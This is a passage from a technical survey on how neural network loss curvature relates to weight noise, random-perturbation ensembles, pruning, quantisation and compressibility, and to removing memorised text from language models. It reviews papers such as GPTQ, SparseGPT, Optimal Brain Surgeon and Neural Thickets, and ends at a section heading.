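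Chen and colleagues also argue that ordinary fine-tuning should do no more harm than random noise, because it aims to improve the model. Their measurements do not support this when both move the weights the same distance. They trained a small language model with 127 million weights, then fine-tuned it on C4, a large collection of web text. Fine-tuning that moved the weights by the equivalent of 0.00005 each raised the model's loss on its original data from 3.05 to 3.51. Random noise a hundred times larger raised it only to 3.07.

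Tolerance to noise may still indicate which models forget less. When the researchers added noise to the weights throughout pretraining, noise of σ = 0.035 raised the resulting model's loss from 3.11 to 3.52, compared with a rise from 3.05 to 7.41 for a model trained ordinarily. At the largest C4 fine-tuning distance they measured, the model trained with noise had a loss of 6.69, against 8.53 for the ordinary model. However, this result comes from a model thousands of times smaller than today's largest.

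### Random changes that seem to improve a model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, report that many small random changes to the weights of a large pretrained model improve its skills. They made 500 noisy copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, adding noise of σ = 0.001 to the weights. On GSM8K, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0 per cent for the model with 0.5 billion weights to 64 per cent for the one with 32 billion. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8 to 60 per cent.

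They describe large models as surrounded by a "thicket" of task experts, and use it in a method called RandOpt:

1. Make 5,000 copies of the model and add Gaussian noise of σ = 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003 to the weights of each.
2. Score every copy on 200 examples of the task.
3. Keep the 50 copies with the highest scores.
4. Give each new question to all 50 and return their most common answer.

RandOpt uses no gradients, and the copies never need to communicate during the search. It raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on Countdown from 10.8 to 63.6 per cent, and that of Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K from 79.8 to 87.1 per cent. Reinforcement learning methods often did worse with the same training computation. But RandOpt took a vote over 50 answers per question, while those methods gave only one, and Gan and Isola found that voting improved them too.

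Some of RandOpt's improvement had little to do with reasoning. When answers were graded strictly on format, RandOpt gained 19.0 percentage points on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B by fixing the format of correct answers, and 12.3 points by correcting wrong ones. It lost 0.7 points on questions that the original model had answered correctly.

The effect requires pretraining. RandOpt scored close to zero on untrained models and did not improve a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights. A much smaller experiment suggests that variety in the training data also matters. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue curves, then tested it on a straight line. After training on many kinds of curve, the network's noisy copies produced many different continuations, some close to the line. When the network was trained only on straight lines, it already continued the line correctly, so random changes could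 not improve it.

The figures of 64 and 60 per cent are less striking than they appear. The models sampled their answers at random in the density measurements, so the scores of equally good copies differ by chance, and about half of the copies that are only as good as the original would match or beat its typical score. The near-zero shares in the smallest model are more informative, because they show that the same noise harmed almost every copy. Much of the trend with size could therefore reflect growing tolerance to noise, as in the basins of Chen and colleagues, rather than a growing number of experts.

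### The same gains without changing the weights

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, October 2026) reproduced the gains and then removed the weight changes step by step. Disturbing all the weights of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct raised its accuracy on Countdown from 66.6 to 90.8 per cent. Disturbing a single component of the first transformer block, such as one of its attention matrices, recovered at least 85 per cent of that gain.

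Dufour and colleagues then randomly changed the model's output scores, leaving all its weights unchanged. A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score and, in these tests, outputs the token with the highest score. The researchers drew one random number per token and added the same numbers to the scores at every step and for every question. Each set of numbers created a separate "copy" of the model, with consistently higher scores for some tokens and lower scores for others. The researchers selected copies and combined their answers by voting, as in RandOpt.

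They compared the methods using Gan and Isola's code, with 5,000 copies and 50 voters for both kinds of random change. Another method skipped selection and took a vote among 50 answers sampled at random from the original model. The table gives accuracy in per cent. USPTO is a test of classifying chemical reactions.

| Model and task | Original | Random weights | Random output scores | Sampling and voting |
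|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B, USPTO | 28.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 13.7 | 53.5 | 57.1 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |

The two kinds of random change did not differ significantly in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Changing the output scores was significantly better in three and worse in the other three.

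Voting alone explains most of the gain in the stronger models. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time and scatters the rest over many wrong answers, none of which appears more than 10 per cent of the time. The most common of 50 answers will almost always be right, even though a single answer is usually wrong. Gan and Isola's voting baseline scored only 66.8 per cent on Countdown with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, whereas Dufour and colleagues' scored 92.0 per cent. This difference accounts for much of the disagreement between the papers.

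The last row of the table suggests that weaker models also benefit from selection. Selection requires tendencies that persist from one question to the next. Both kinds of random change produce these, but ordinary sampling does not. Selection can also reward a model for giving the same answer to every question. On USPTO, both methods scored exactly 31.9 per cent with every Qwen model, which is the score for always naming the most common type of reaction.

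To first order, adding small noise σε to a model's weights changes its output scores by σJε, where J is the Jacobian of the scores with respect to the weights. This approximation correctly predicted 89.7 per cent of the cases in which noise changed OLMo's most likely next token at σ = 0.001, but only 47.2 per cent at σ = 0.004. Weight noise differs from adding fixed random numbers to the scores because J depends on the text so far, but the difference seems to matter little for these tasks.

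### What remains of the geometric explanation

Dufour and colleagues also looked for experts among OLMo's selected copies. The 50 best directions were no more similar to one another than random directions are. The best single copy gained 11 points on the 200 examples used to select it, but only 2.4 points on new questions. On 200 held-out questions, selected copies averaged 69.7 per cent, random copies 69.4 per cent and the original model 67.7 per cent. Most of the selected copies' apparent skill was therefore luck on the examples used to select them.

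Luck could also explain why the copies looked like specialists. Gan and Isola ranked 500 noisy copies on seven tasks and found that, in larger models, the rankings agreed less from task to task. They concluded that different copies are good at different things. But if noise hardly affects a large model's skills, each ranking is mostly chance, so the rankings would differ between tasks anyway. In a small model, noise badly damages some copies on every task, which makes the rankings more alike. Retesting the same copies on fresh questions from each task would distinguish between the two explanations.

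The best-supported part of the geometric account is that large models tolerate random weight noise. Noise large enough to change their wording and individual answers can leave them about as capable on average. Voting among noisy copies would not work without this tolerance. There is little evidence that random noise often produces a lasting expert.

Weights that do better on a given task can still lie close to the trained ones. Gan and Isola used evolution strategies, which repeatedly combine the random weight changes that score well, to raise Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on Countdown from 10.0 to 55.6 per cent without voting. They also fine-tuned the same model on answers from the 50 selected copies, which raised its GSM8K accuracy from 79.8 to 84.3 per cent. Both methods follow a signal over many steps, so the results show that good directions exist but not that they are common. Dufour and colleagues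 do not rule out useful structure near the trained weights, and their language experiments used models with at most 7 billion weights.

### How sensitivity changes during pretraining

A model's tolerance to weight changes varies during training. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, followed language models with 93 and 170 million weights. The largest Hessian eigenvalues were very low before training, jumped after the first update and then fell sharply. Over the same early period, the loss curve along a fixed random direction widened.

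This early sharpness helps explain why training usually starts with a warmup, a gradual rise in the learning rate. On a quadratic loss, if the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2, each gradient step ends farther from the minimum than it began. When Zhou and colleagues cut the warmup to 16 steps, the loss reached a plateau near the end of the warmup at every learning rate they tried, and higher rates produced higher spikes. Over most of the range they tested, the best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak learning rate. The evidence for the mechanism is indirect, because they tracked the curvature of the ordinary Hessian but trained with AdamW, which rescales each weight's step and so makes stability depend on the rescaled curvature.

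Later in training, the width depended on the batch size, which is the amount of text used for each step. After 20,480 steps, batches of 0.49 million tokens had led to wide basins and batches of 7.8 million tokens to narrower ones with lower loss. Zhou and colleagues explain this with a model in which noisy training visits basin i with a probability proportional to exp(−Fᵢ/τ), where

Fᵢ = Lᵢ + (τ/2) log det Hᵢ.

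Here Lᵢ and Hᵢ are the loss and Hessian at the bottom of the basin, and the noise level τ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Suppose one basin's loss is 0.01 lower than another's, but its log det H is 10 higher. Training favours the deeper basin if τ is below 0.002 and the wider one if τ is above 0.002.

The formula requires every eigenvalue of H to be positive. Real networks have exactly flat directions, for which log det H is minus infinity, so the theorem cannot apply to them as it stands. The batch-size comparison also confounds the effect of noise with the effect of the amount of training data, since the large-batch model was trained on about 160 billion tokens and the small-batch model on only about 10 billion. Another experiment gives better support for the role of noise. Multiplying the batch size by 16, dividing the learning rate by 16, or doing both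 by a factor of 4 produced almost the same loss curve. However, that experiment measured the loss, not the width of the basin.

Very long pretraining may make models more sensitive to weight changes. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Jacob Springer, Sachin Goyal and colleagues found that both fine-tuning and Gaussian weight noise harmed models more if they had been pretrained on more text. For example, after instruction tuning, a version of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2 per cent worse on several benchmarks than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

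Chen and colleagues saw the opposite trend in their 127-million-weight model, whose basin kept widening during pretraining, and suggested that longer training might make models more robust. The two findings may describe different stages of training, since the small model was trained on roughly 160 tokens per weight and OLMo-1B on more than 2,000. The learning rate could matter too, because Zhou and colleagues argue that lowering it late in training favours deeper, narrower basins. Noise of a fixed size is also a smaller relative change once the weights have grown, so it is not an equivalent test at every stage. An experiment that separately varied the amount of text, the learning rate and the size of the noise relative to the weights could show what explains the difference. It would also help predict how much error from low-precision storage a model can tolerate at each stage.

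## Pruning and quantisation

Language models are often too large for the memory of the hardware meant to run them. Engineers shrink them mainly by pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero, and by quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a few allowed values. A weight is usually stored in 16 bits, and quantising it to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values. Both methods change the trained weights, so they work only if most of that change lies in directions where the loss hardly rises.

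Flat directions make such moves possible, but having many of them does not make any single weight dispensable. Pruning moves the network along one axis of parameter space, whereas a flat direction usually mixes many weights. In the two-weight model f(x) = w₁w₂x at (1, 1), one of the two principal directions is flat, yet setting either weight to zero makes the output zero for every input. Each axis has a curvature of 1, halfway between the flat direction's 0 and the stiff direction's 2. (Deleting low-curvature mixtures of weights is a different kind of edit, which the next section covers.)

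### The cost of deleting one weight

In 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, used the Hessian H to choose which weights to delete. Deleting weight i changes it by −wᵢ and leaves the others alone. At a minimum, the second-order cost ½dᵀHd of this step reduces to a single term:

cost = ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ².

One way to prune a network is to train it, delete the weights whose removal is estimated to increase the loss least, retrain and repeat. Magnitude pruning instead deletes the smallest weights first, which amounts to assuming that all the diagonal Hessian entries Hᵢᵢ are equal. In practice, a small weight can have a large Hᵢᵢ.

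The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss stays quadratic over the whole step from the weight's current value to zero. Using it to prune several weights at once also assumes that the total increase in loss is the sum of the individual increases, which ignores the off-diagonal entries of H.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the formula on a digit classifier with 2,578 adjustable weights. The predicted rise in error matched the actual rise until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30 per cent, after which the actual rise was larger. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 weights, or 60 per cent, with almost no change in training or test error. In an earlier network of 10,000 weights, the same calculation suggested that a whole layer was expendable, and removing it halved the number of weights. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by half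 on the test set, but the network misclassified fewer test images.

### Letting the other weights compensate

The off-diagonal entries matter because other weights can take over the work of a deleted one. Suppose that two weights both equal 0.5 and that

H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]].

For a linear unit whose two inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the Hessian has eigenvalues 1.9, along (1, 1)/√2, and 0.1, along (1, −1)/√2. If both weights are 0.5, deleting one raises the loss by ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 0.125. Deleting both raises it by 0.475, rather than the 0.25 obtained by adding the two separate increases, because the combined change lies along the high-curvature direction. If the weights are instead 0.5 and −0.5, deleting both raises the loss by only 0.025, which is less than deleting either one alone.

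Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993), introduced a method called Optimal Brain Surgeon, which adjusts the remaining weights at the same time. It looks for the step d that minimises ½dᵀHd while still satisfying dᵢ = −wᵢ. The derivation is short:

1. Add the condition with a Lagrange multiplier μ, which gives ½dᵀHd + μ(dᵢ + wᵢ).
2. Set the derivative with respect to d to zero. This gives Hd = −μeᵢ, where eᵢ is the unit vector along weight i, so d = −μH⁻¹eᵢ.
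3. Impose dᵢ = −wᵢ, which gives μ = wᵢ/[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.
4. Substitute d into ½dᵀHd. The cost is wᵢ²/(2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ).

In the example, [H⁻¹]₁₁ is 1/0.19, or about 5.26, so deleting the first weight raises the loss by 0.25/(2 × 5.26), or about 0.024. The step is (−0.5, +0.45), which raises the second weight to 0.95. Because the two inputs usually rise and fall together, this adjustment compensates for most of the deletion, and the loss rises by about a fifth as much as it would if the second weight stayed fixed.

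The increase in loss is smaller because of the flat direction. The entry [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ equals the sum of uₖᵢ²/λₖ over all eigenvectors, where uₖᵢ is the component of the k-th eigenvector along weight i. A single eigenvector with a small eigenvalue λ and a component a along weight i therefore limits the increase in loss to at most λwᵢ²/(2a²). Here λ = 0.1 and a² = ½, so the increase is at most 0.025. In a linear model with m exactly flat directions, one can usually set m weights to zero without changing any training prediction, because moving along m free directions can satisfy the m conditions that those weights equal zero.

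This guarantee does not hold for nonlinear networks. For the two-weight model at (1, 1), the same method deletes w₂, raises w₁ to 2 to compensate, and predicts no increase in loss. But the product of the weights is then 0, so the loss is ½, the same as without compensation. The prediction fails because the step follows the flat direction far beyond the point where the valley curves away from it.

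H⁻¹ does not exist when some directions are exactly flat. Hassibi and Stork used the Gauss-Newton matrix and added a small constant to each of its eigenvalues, which makes it invertible and penalises very long steps.

Every network Hassibi and Stork examined had a strongly non-diagonal Hessian. One had nine weights and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage sometimes deleted a weight that this network needed, and retraining could not repair the damage. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted the correct weight from every starting point. On three small logic problems, it cut networks from 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no loss of accuracy.

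### One layer at a time

A language model with 175 billion weights has a Hessian with about 3 × 10²² entries, which is too large to invert. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) and *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) instead apply the algebra of Optimal Brain Surgeon to one layer at a time. Both methods run a small sample of text through the model, record the inputs X that reach a layer, and adjust the layer's weights W to keep its outputs WX as close as possible to the originals.

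If a row of the weight matrix W changes by d, the squared error in its outputs is dᵀXXᵀd. A layer's outputs are linear in its own weights, so this expression is exactly quadratic for steps of any size, and the failure of the two-weight model cannot occur within a layer. The matrix XXᵀ is the same for every row and is small, with only as many rows and columns as the layer has inputs. Its flat directions come from inputs that are weak or strongly correlated, as in the example with correlation 0.9.

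SparseGPT uses these formulas to prune. An exact solution would need a separate inverse for each row, since each row loses different weights. SparseGPT instead works through the columns from left to right and compensates for each deletion only with weights further to the right. This lets all the rows share one sequence of inverses. Pruning a 175-billion-weight model then takes about four hours on a single graphics processor.

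GPTQ uses the same formulas to quantise, with the rounding error in place of the deleted weight. In the example with two weights of 0.5, suppose only multiples of 0.3 are allowed. Plain rounding moves both weights to 0.6, which raises the loss by 0.019. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.6, lowers the second to 0.41 to compensate, and then rounds the second to 0.3. This raises the loss by only 0.007, even though 0.3 is further from 0.5 than 0.6 is.

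Near-zero eigenvalues cause numerical problems here too. In models with more than a few billion weights, errors in the repeated inversions almost always spoiled at least a few layers. Frantar and colleagues solved this by computing the inverses in a more stable way and adding 1 per cent of the average diagonal entry to each diagonal entry.

The table shows results for OPT, a family of language models that Meta released in 2022. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens.

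| Perplexity on WikiText-2 | 125 million weights | 2.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 27.65 | 12.47 | 10.13 | 8.34 |
| Half of the weights deleted, smallest first | 193 | 265 | 12,000 | 43,000 |
| Half of the weights deleted, SparseGPT | 36.85 | 13.48 | 11.17 | 8.21 |
| 4 bits, plain rounding | 37.28 | 16.92 | 11.32 | 10.54 |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 31.12 | 12.87 | 10.31 | 8.37 |
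| 3 bits, plain rounding | 1,300 | 16,000 | 3,400 | 7,300 |
| 3 bits, GPTQ | 53.85 | 16.88 | 11.61 | 8.68 |

The largest model remains usable only with compensation. The slight improvement after pruning seems to be specific to this dataset. At 3 bits per weight, the model fits on one 80-gigabyte processor instead of five. Deleting half the weights and storing the rest at 4 bits takes the same memory as 3-bit quantisation but gave a better perplexity, 8.29. Graphics processors make best use of zeros in a regular pattern, but creating such a pattern by deleting two of every four consecutive weights raised the perplexity to 8.74.

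Larger models were easier to compress, which Frantar and Alistarh tentatively attribute to larger models having more surplus weights. OPT-175B had unusually many weights for its training data, roughly one per token, so it may have had more surplus weights than current models do. Perplexity is calculated from an average loss, so two models with similar perplexity can still make different predictions.

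These results can be consistent with the block-diagonal test of Granziol and Juarev, in which a layer's own block of the Hessian missed most of the curvature. Coupling between layers does little harm if the errors in different layers are largely unrelated. GPTQ also fits each layer to the inputs it receives from earlier layers that have already been quantised. Frantar and colleagues found that this noticeably improved the results, although it does not undo the errors those layers have introduced.

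Recent work tries to correct what the layer-by-layer objective leaves out. In *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding* (2025), Albert Tseng, Zhaofeng Sun and Christopher De Sa rounded each layer using an approximate Hessian of the whole model's Kullback-Leibler divergence, which weights errors in a layer's outputs by their effect on the final predictions. This reduced the divergence from the original model by about 30 per cent. *G²PTQ* (2026) builds on GPTQ with a method called generalized gradient compensation. Developers can also train a model to work at low precision, as OpenAI did in the last stage of training gpt-oss-120b. The model, released in August 2025, stores more than 90 per cent of its weights at 4.25 bits each and fits on one 80-gigabyte processor.

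### Rounding as random noise

For plain rounding, a simple formula gives the expected damage. If the allowed values are a distance Δ apart, rounding moves each weight by at most Δ/2. Suppose that the errors are independent and equally likely to take any value between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. Their mean is then zero, and their variance is

(1/Δ) ∫ x² dx from −Δ/2 to Δ/2 = Δ²/12.

In the second-order cost ½dᵀHd, the off-diagonal terms average to zero because the errors are independent. Each diagonal term contributes ½HᵢᵢΔ²/12, so the expected rise in loss is

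Δ² tr(H) / 24.

This is the earlier formula for Gaussian noise, σ²tr(H)/2, with σ² = Δ²/12. It holds even away from a minimum if the loss is close to quadratic, because the slope's contribution also averages to zero.

Take the made-up spectrum with a trace of 1,010 and about a million weights, and suppose that all the weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1:

| Bits per weight | Spacing Δ | Expected rise in loss |
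|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.00078 | 0.000026 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 0.0066 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Each bit removed doubles Δ and quadruples the damage.

### Where the noise formula fails

The OPT results allow a rough check of the formula. Frantar and colleagues spread the allowed values evenly between the smallest and largest weight in each row, which gives 15 intervals at 4 bits and 7 at 3 bits. Going from 4 to 3 bits should therefore multiply the rise in loss by (15/7)², or about 4.6. For OPT-175B, plain rounding to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.23, so the formula predicts a rise of about 1.1 at 3 bits, but the actual rise was 6.8. For BLOOM, a model of similar size, the formula predicts 0.14, and the actual rise was 4.3. The steps at 3 bits are evidently too large for the quadratic approximation to hold.

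The errors also stop being uniform and random when Δ is large compared with most of the weights. Suppose a row has one weight of 1 and the rest are around 0.02. Because of the large weight, the allowed values must run from −1 to 1. With 15 intervals, they are 0.13 apart, which is too coarse to preserve the differences between the small weights. Giving each group of 128 weights its own scale limits the problem. For OPT-175B quantised to 3 bits with GPTQ, this lowered perplexity from 8.68 to 8.45 and added about 0.15 bits per weight.

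Some methods also round the activations, the signals passing through the network, and the formula does not cover the resulting errors. In large models, a few activations are far larger than the rest, and rounding them all on one scale can ruin the output. One remedy is to keep the large ones at higher precision.

The most extreme exceptions are individual weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Mengxia Yu, De Wang and colleagues deleted a single weight from Llama-7B, which has about 7 billion. Perplexity rose more than a hundredfold, and accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell to the level of guessing. Deleting 7,000 other large weights, some of them larger, did much less damage. Yu and colleagues found a handful of these "super weights" in each of several models, typically in an early layer. The one in Llama-7B produces an enormous activation that skip connections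 carry through the rest of the network, so deleting the weight changes the input to nearly every later layer.

A model with a super weight can still have many flat directions, since one steep direction among 7 billion barely changes their number. It can also tolerate random noise, because small noise changes a super weight only slightly, whereas deletion changes it by its whole size. When Yu and colleagues preserved the super weight and clipped the other extreme values, plain rounding worked well even with large groups of weights sharing a scale.

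### How training affects quantisation

If curvature determines the damage from rounding, that damage should depend on how the model was trained. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) applied GPTQ at 3 and 4 bits to hundreds of saved versions of openly released models with up to 32 billion weights, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens of text. They measured quantisation error as the relative increase in loss.

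SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, is the clearest case because its learning rate stayed constant for about 10 trillion tokens before it fell. The quantisation error rose early in training, stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens, and then increased sharply as the learning rate fell, while the unquantised model's loss improved. In the OLMo 2 models, which have 1 to 32 billion weights, the error rose slowly while the learning rate fell slowly, and jumped when the learning rate fell steeply.

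Researchers disagree about whether very long pretraining makes models fragile. Two studies from 2024, by Tanishq Kumar and colleagues and by Xu Ouyang and colleagues, concluded that quantisation does more harm to models trained on more data. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that the learning rate confounds this comparison. They trained a model with 160 million weights and lowered the learning rate to zero at several points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. The quantisation error rose sharply each time but ended at a similar level, regardless of the amount of data. When they repeated the experiment of Kumar and colleagues with its original schedule, in which the learning rate falls gradually throughout training, more data again seemed to make quantisation more harmful.

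The controlled runs are good evidence that the learning rate matters, but they do not rule out an effect of data. In a smaller model, with 70 million weights, the error still grew with the amount of text, though more slowly. The 160-million-weight model was also trained on at most 625 tokens per weight, compared with more than 2,000 for the overtrained OLMo-1B in the previous section.

Training with a higher peak learning rate reduced quantisation error, in some cases without making the unquantised model worse. Stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, also reduced the error, but by less. Averaging the weights from several points in a run at a constant learning rate helped too. The averaged model was worse than the runs with a falling learning rate at full precision, but had lower loss at 3 bits.

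Curvature is a plausible explanation for the rise in quantisation error when the learning rate falls. In the 160-million-weight model, the trace of the Hessian stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the rate fell, much as the quantisation error did. The noise formula predicts that the error will follow the trace in this way if the spacing Δ stays the same. Higher learning rates also led to a smaller trace, and quantisation raised the loss of those models less even though it moved their weights further. However, the evidence is a correlation in one small model, and GPTQ's errors are not random noise, so the trace may not account for the whole effect.

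### Compressibility and the local learning coefficient

The trace measures the damage from one way of compressing a network. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) ask how short a description of the network could be in principle. They relate this length to the learning coefficient λ, the exponent that sets how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the loss tolerance decreases.

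They consider a message in two parts, in which a sender first describes a model and then sends n examples encoded with its help. The better the model predicts the examples, the shorter the second part. Their proof that a good code exists runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose a finite list of predicted distributions such that every distribution the network can produce lies within a Kullback-Leibler divergence ε of one on the list.
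2. Give each entry a description of length log(V₀/V), where V₀ is the volume of the whole parameter space and V is the volume of the weights whose predictions lie within ε of that entry. Functions that take up more of parameter space get shorter descriptions.
3. Make ε proportional to 1/n. A finer list would lengthen the description of the model without shortening the rest of the message appreciably.
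4. By the volume law, V shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so the description has a length of about λ log n.

Compared with a code based on the true distribution, the whole message is longer by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded term, where m is the multiplicity. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that the network can represent the true distribution exactly.

For a million examples, the leading term is about 20,900 bits for a regular model with 2,100 weights (λ = 1,050), but only about 7,300 bits for the squaring network described earlier, which has the same number of weights and an LLC of 367.5. However, the theorem proves only that such a code exists, and using it would require volumes that nobody can compute for a large network.

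Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument for ordinary rounding. Rounding d weights to a grid with spacing h divides parameter space into cells of volume h^d. If a cell can be as large as the region where the loss rises by at most ε, then h^d is about ε^λ, and each weight needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits.

But a cell with the same volume as the region may not fit inside it. If the loss rises by ½(d₁ + d₂)² when two weights change by d₁ and d₂, the low-loss region is a diagonal strip and λ is ½. A square cell fits inside the strip only if its side is at most √(2ε), so the two weights together need about log₂(1/ε) bits, twice what the volume suggests. The extra bits are needed because the flat direction mixes the two weights, which is also the difficulty with pruning. If the flat direction lay along one weight's axis, that weight would need no bits.

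Urdshals and colleagues experimented on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, saved at various points in training. They rounded the weights to evenly spaced values, choosing the range that gave the lowest loss, and recorded the smallest number of intervals that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. This number increased with the estimated LLC. Over selected stretches of training, a straight line accounted for at least 98 per cent of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98).

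This striking fit supports the theory less strongly than it appears to. Both quantities generally rise during training, and any two steadily rising quantities will be strongly correlated. Plotting the number of intervals against the training step gave similar curves. Pythia's learning rate also fell throughout this period, which may have made the models harder to quantise. According to the argument, the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of intervals, should rise in a straight line. Over a narrow range, this is hard to distinguish from a straight-line rise in the number of intervals.

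Another problem is that the estimates were only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. For the 6.9-billion-weight model at a tolerance of 0.5, the formula would give roughly a ten-millionth of a bit per weight. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the values are unrealistic and use them only to compare saved versions of the same model.

The settings of their sampler suggest another explanation for the correlation. If the loss were quadratic wherever the sampler went, the LLC estimate would equal half of MacKay's effective dimension with z = 10. Directions with curvature far below 10 would then contribute to the estimate in proportion to their curvature, as they do to the trace. The damage from rounding also depends on the trace, so the estimate and the damage could rise together even if the true LLC played no part.

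Other kinds of compression followed the LLC estimates less closely. When the largest weight set the range of allowed values, the number of intervals still rose with the LLC, but the relationship was less linear. Urdshals and colleagues also replaced weight matrices with products of narrower ones. Models with higher LLC estimates mostly tolerated less of this compression, although the trend levelled off late in the training of the largest model. Tolerance to noise proportional to each weight mostly fell as the LLC rose, as the theory predicts. Noise of a fixed size gave no clear pattern, probably because the weights changed in size during training. To test pruning, the researchers deleted attention heads at random and retrained the models for 1,000 steps, but the resulting loss curves were too uneven to compare with the LLC.

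## What low-curvature weight components still do

Pruning deletes individual weights, but most eigenvectors of the Hessian mix many weights together. One can also delete a mixture by removing the trained weights' component along one eigenvector. The network may depend on that component even if the curvature along the eigenvector is close to zero, because low curvature only means that a small step from the trained weights barely changes the average training loss.

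### Deleting a component is a long step

The component of a weight vector w along a unit vector u is u·w. Deleting it turns w into w − (u·w)u, a step of length |u·w| along u. If w is at a minimum and u is an eigenvector of the loss Hessian with eigenvalue λ, the second-order estimate of the increase in loss is ½λ(u·w)². This estimate has the same form as the one for deleting a single weight and is just as unreliable over long steps.

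In the two-weight model f(x) = w₁w₂x, the weight vector (1, 1) is at right angles to the flat direction at that point, so deleting its flat component changes nothing. The weights (2, ½) compute the same function, but there the flat direction is (4, −1)/√17 and the component along it is about 1.82. Deleting that component leaves the weights at about (0.24, 0.94) and reduces the output for x = 1 from 1 to 0.22, although the second-order formula predicts no change in loss.

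Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, deleted components from a real network. They trained LeNet, with about 137,000 weights, until it labelled every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. They then computed the 10,000 stiffest eigenvectors and deleted the weights' components along them, starting with the stiffest and adding more each time:

| Components deleted, from the stiffest down | Share of all directions | Test accuracy |
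|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 63% |
| 35 | 0.03% | 54% |
| 5,000 | 3.6% | 44% |
| About 7,000 | 5.1% | 10% |

With ten classes, guessing would achieve 10 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell most steeply after the 6,000th eigenvector, where the curvature is much lower than at the start of the list. The first 35 eigenvalues were all above about 0.4, but the 5,000th was only about 0.005. Kühn and Rosenow suggest that accuracy fell sharply at this late stage because the weight vector has far larger components along these low-curvature eigenvectors than a random vector would.

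The experiment shows that directions with roughly a hundredth of the curvature of the stiff ones can matter a great deal. It does not show that the flattest directions matter, because all the deleted components were among the stiffest 5 per cent and the other 130,000 stayed in place. The network had also already lost its stiffest components by the time the accuracy collapsed, so deleting only the last thousand might have done less damage. Deleting components in order from the flattest upwards would test more directly whether the flattest ones matter.

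### Flat on average, stiff for a few inputs

A direction with low average curvature can still strongly affect a few examples, and memorised text is a likely case. If a direction has a curvature of 100 on one passage out of 10 million and zero on all the others, its average curvature is only 0.00001, compared with 1 for a direction that has a curvature of 1 on every passage.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used this difference to remove memorised text from OLMo-2 7B, a language model with openly available training data. They needed the whole range of curvature within a large weight matrix, so they used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). Their edit works as follows:

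1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. At each weight matrix W, record the inputs a and the gradients g of the loss with respect to the matrix's outputs.
2. Average aaᵀ and ggᵀ over the text. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the first average, and uᵢ and νᵢ those of the second.
3. Combine every uᵢ with every vⱼ to form a component uᵢvⱼᵀ, which is a matrix the same size as W. Its estimated curvature is νᵢμⱼ.
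4. Write W as a sum of these components. Keep those with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

The product in the third step comes from the chain rule. Changing W by a small amount t along uvᵀ changes the loss on one token by about t(u·g)(v·a). The Fisher information matrix's curvature along uvᵀ is therefore the average of (u·g)²(v·a)². K-FAC approximates this by the product of the averages of (u·g)² and (v·a)², which is exact only if the two squared terms are uncorrelated.

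Keeping most of the curvature can mean deleting most of the components. If the input eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the gradient eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2, their products give the four components curvatures of 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. A target of 60 per cent of the total curvature keeps only the first component, which has 72 per cent. Merullo and colleagues used that target for two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer model.

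### Recitation, facts and arithmetic

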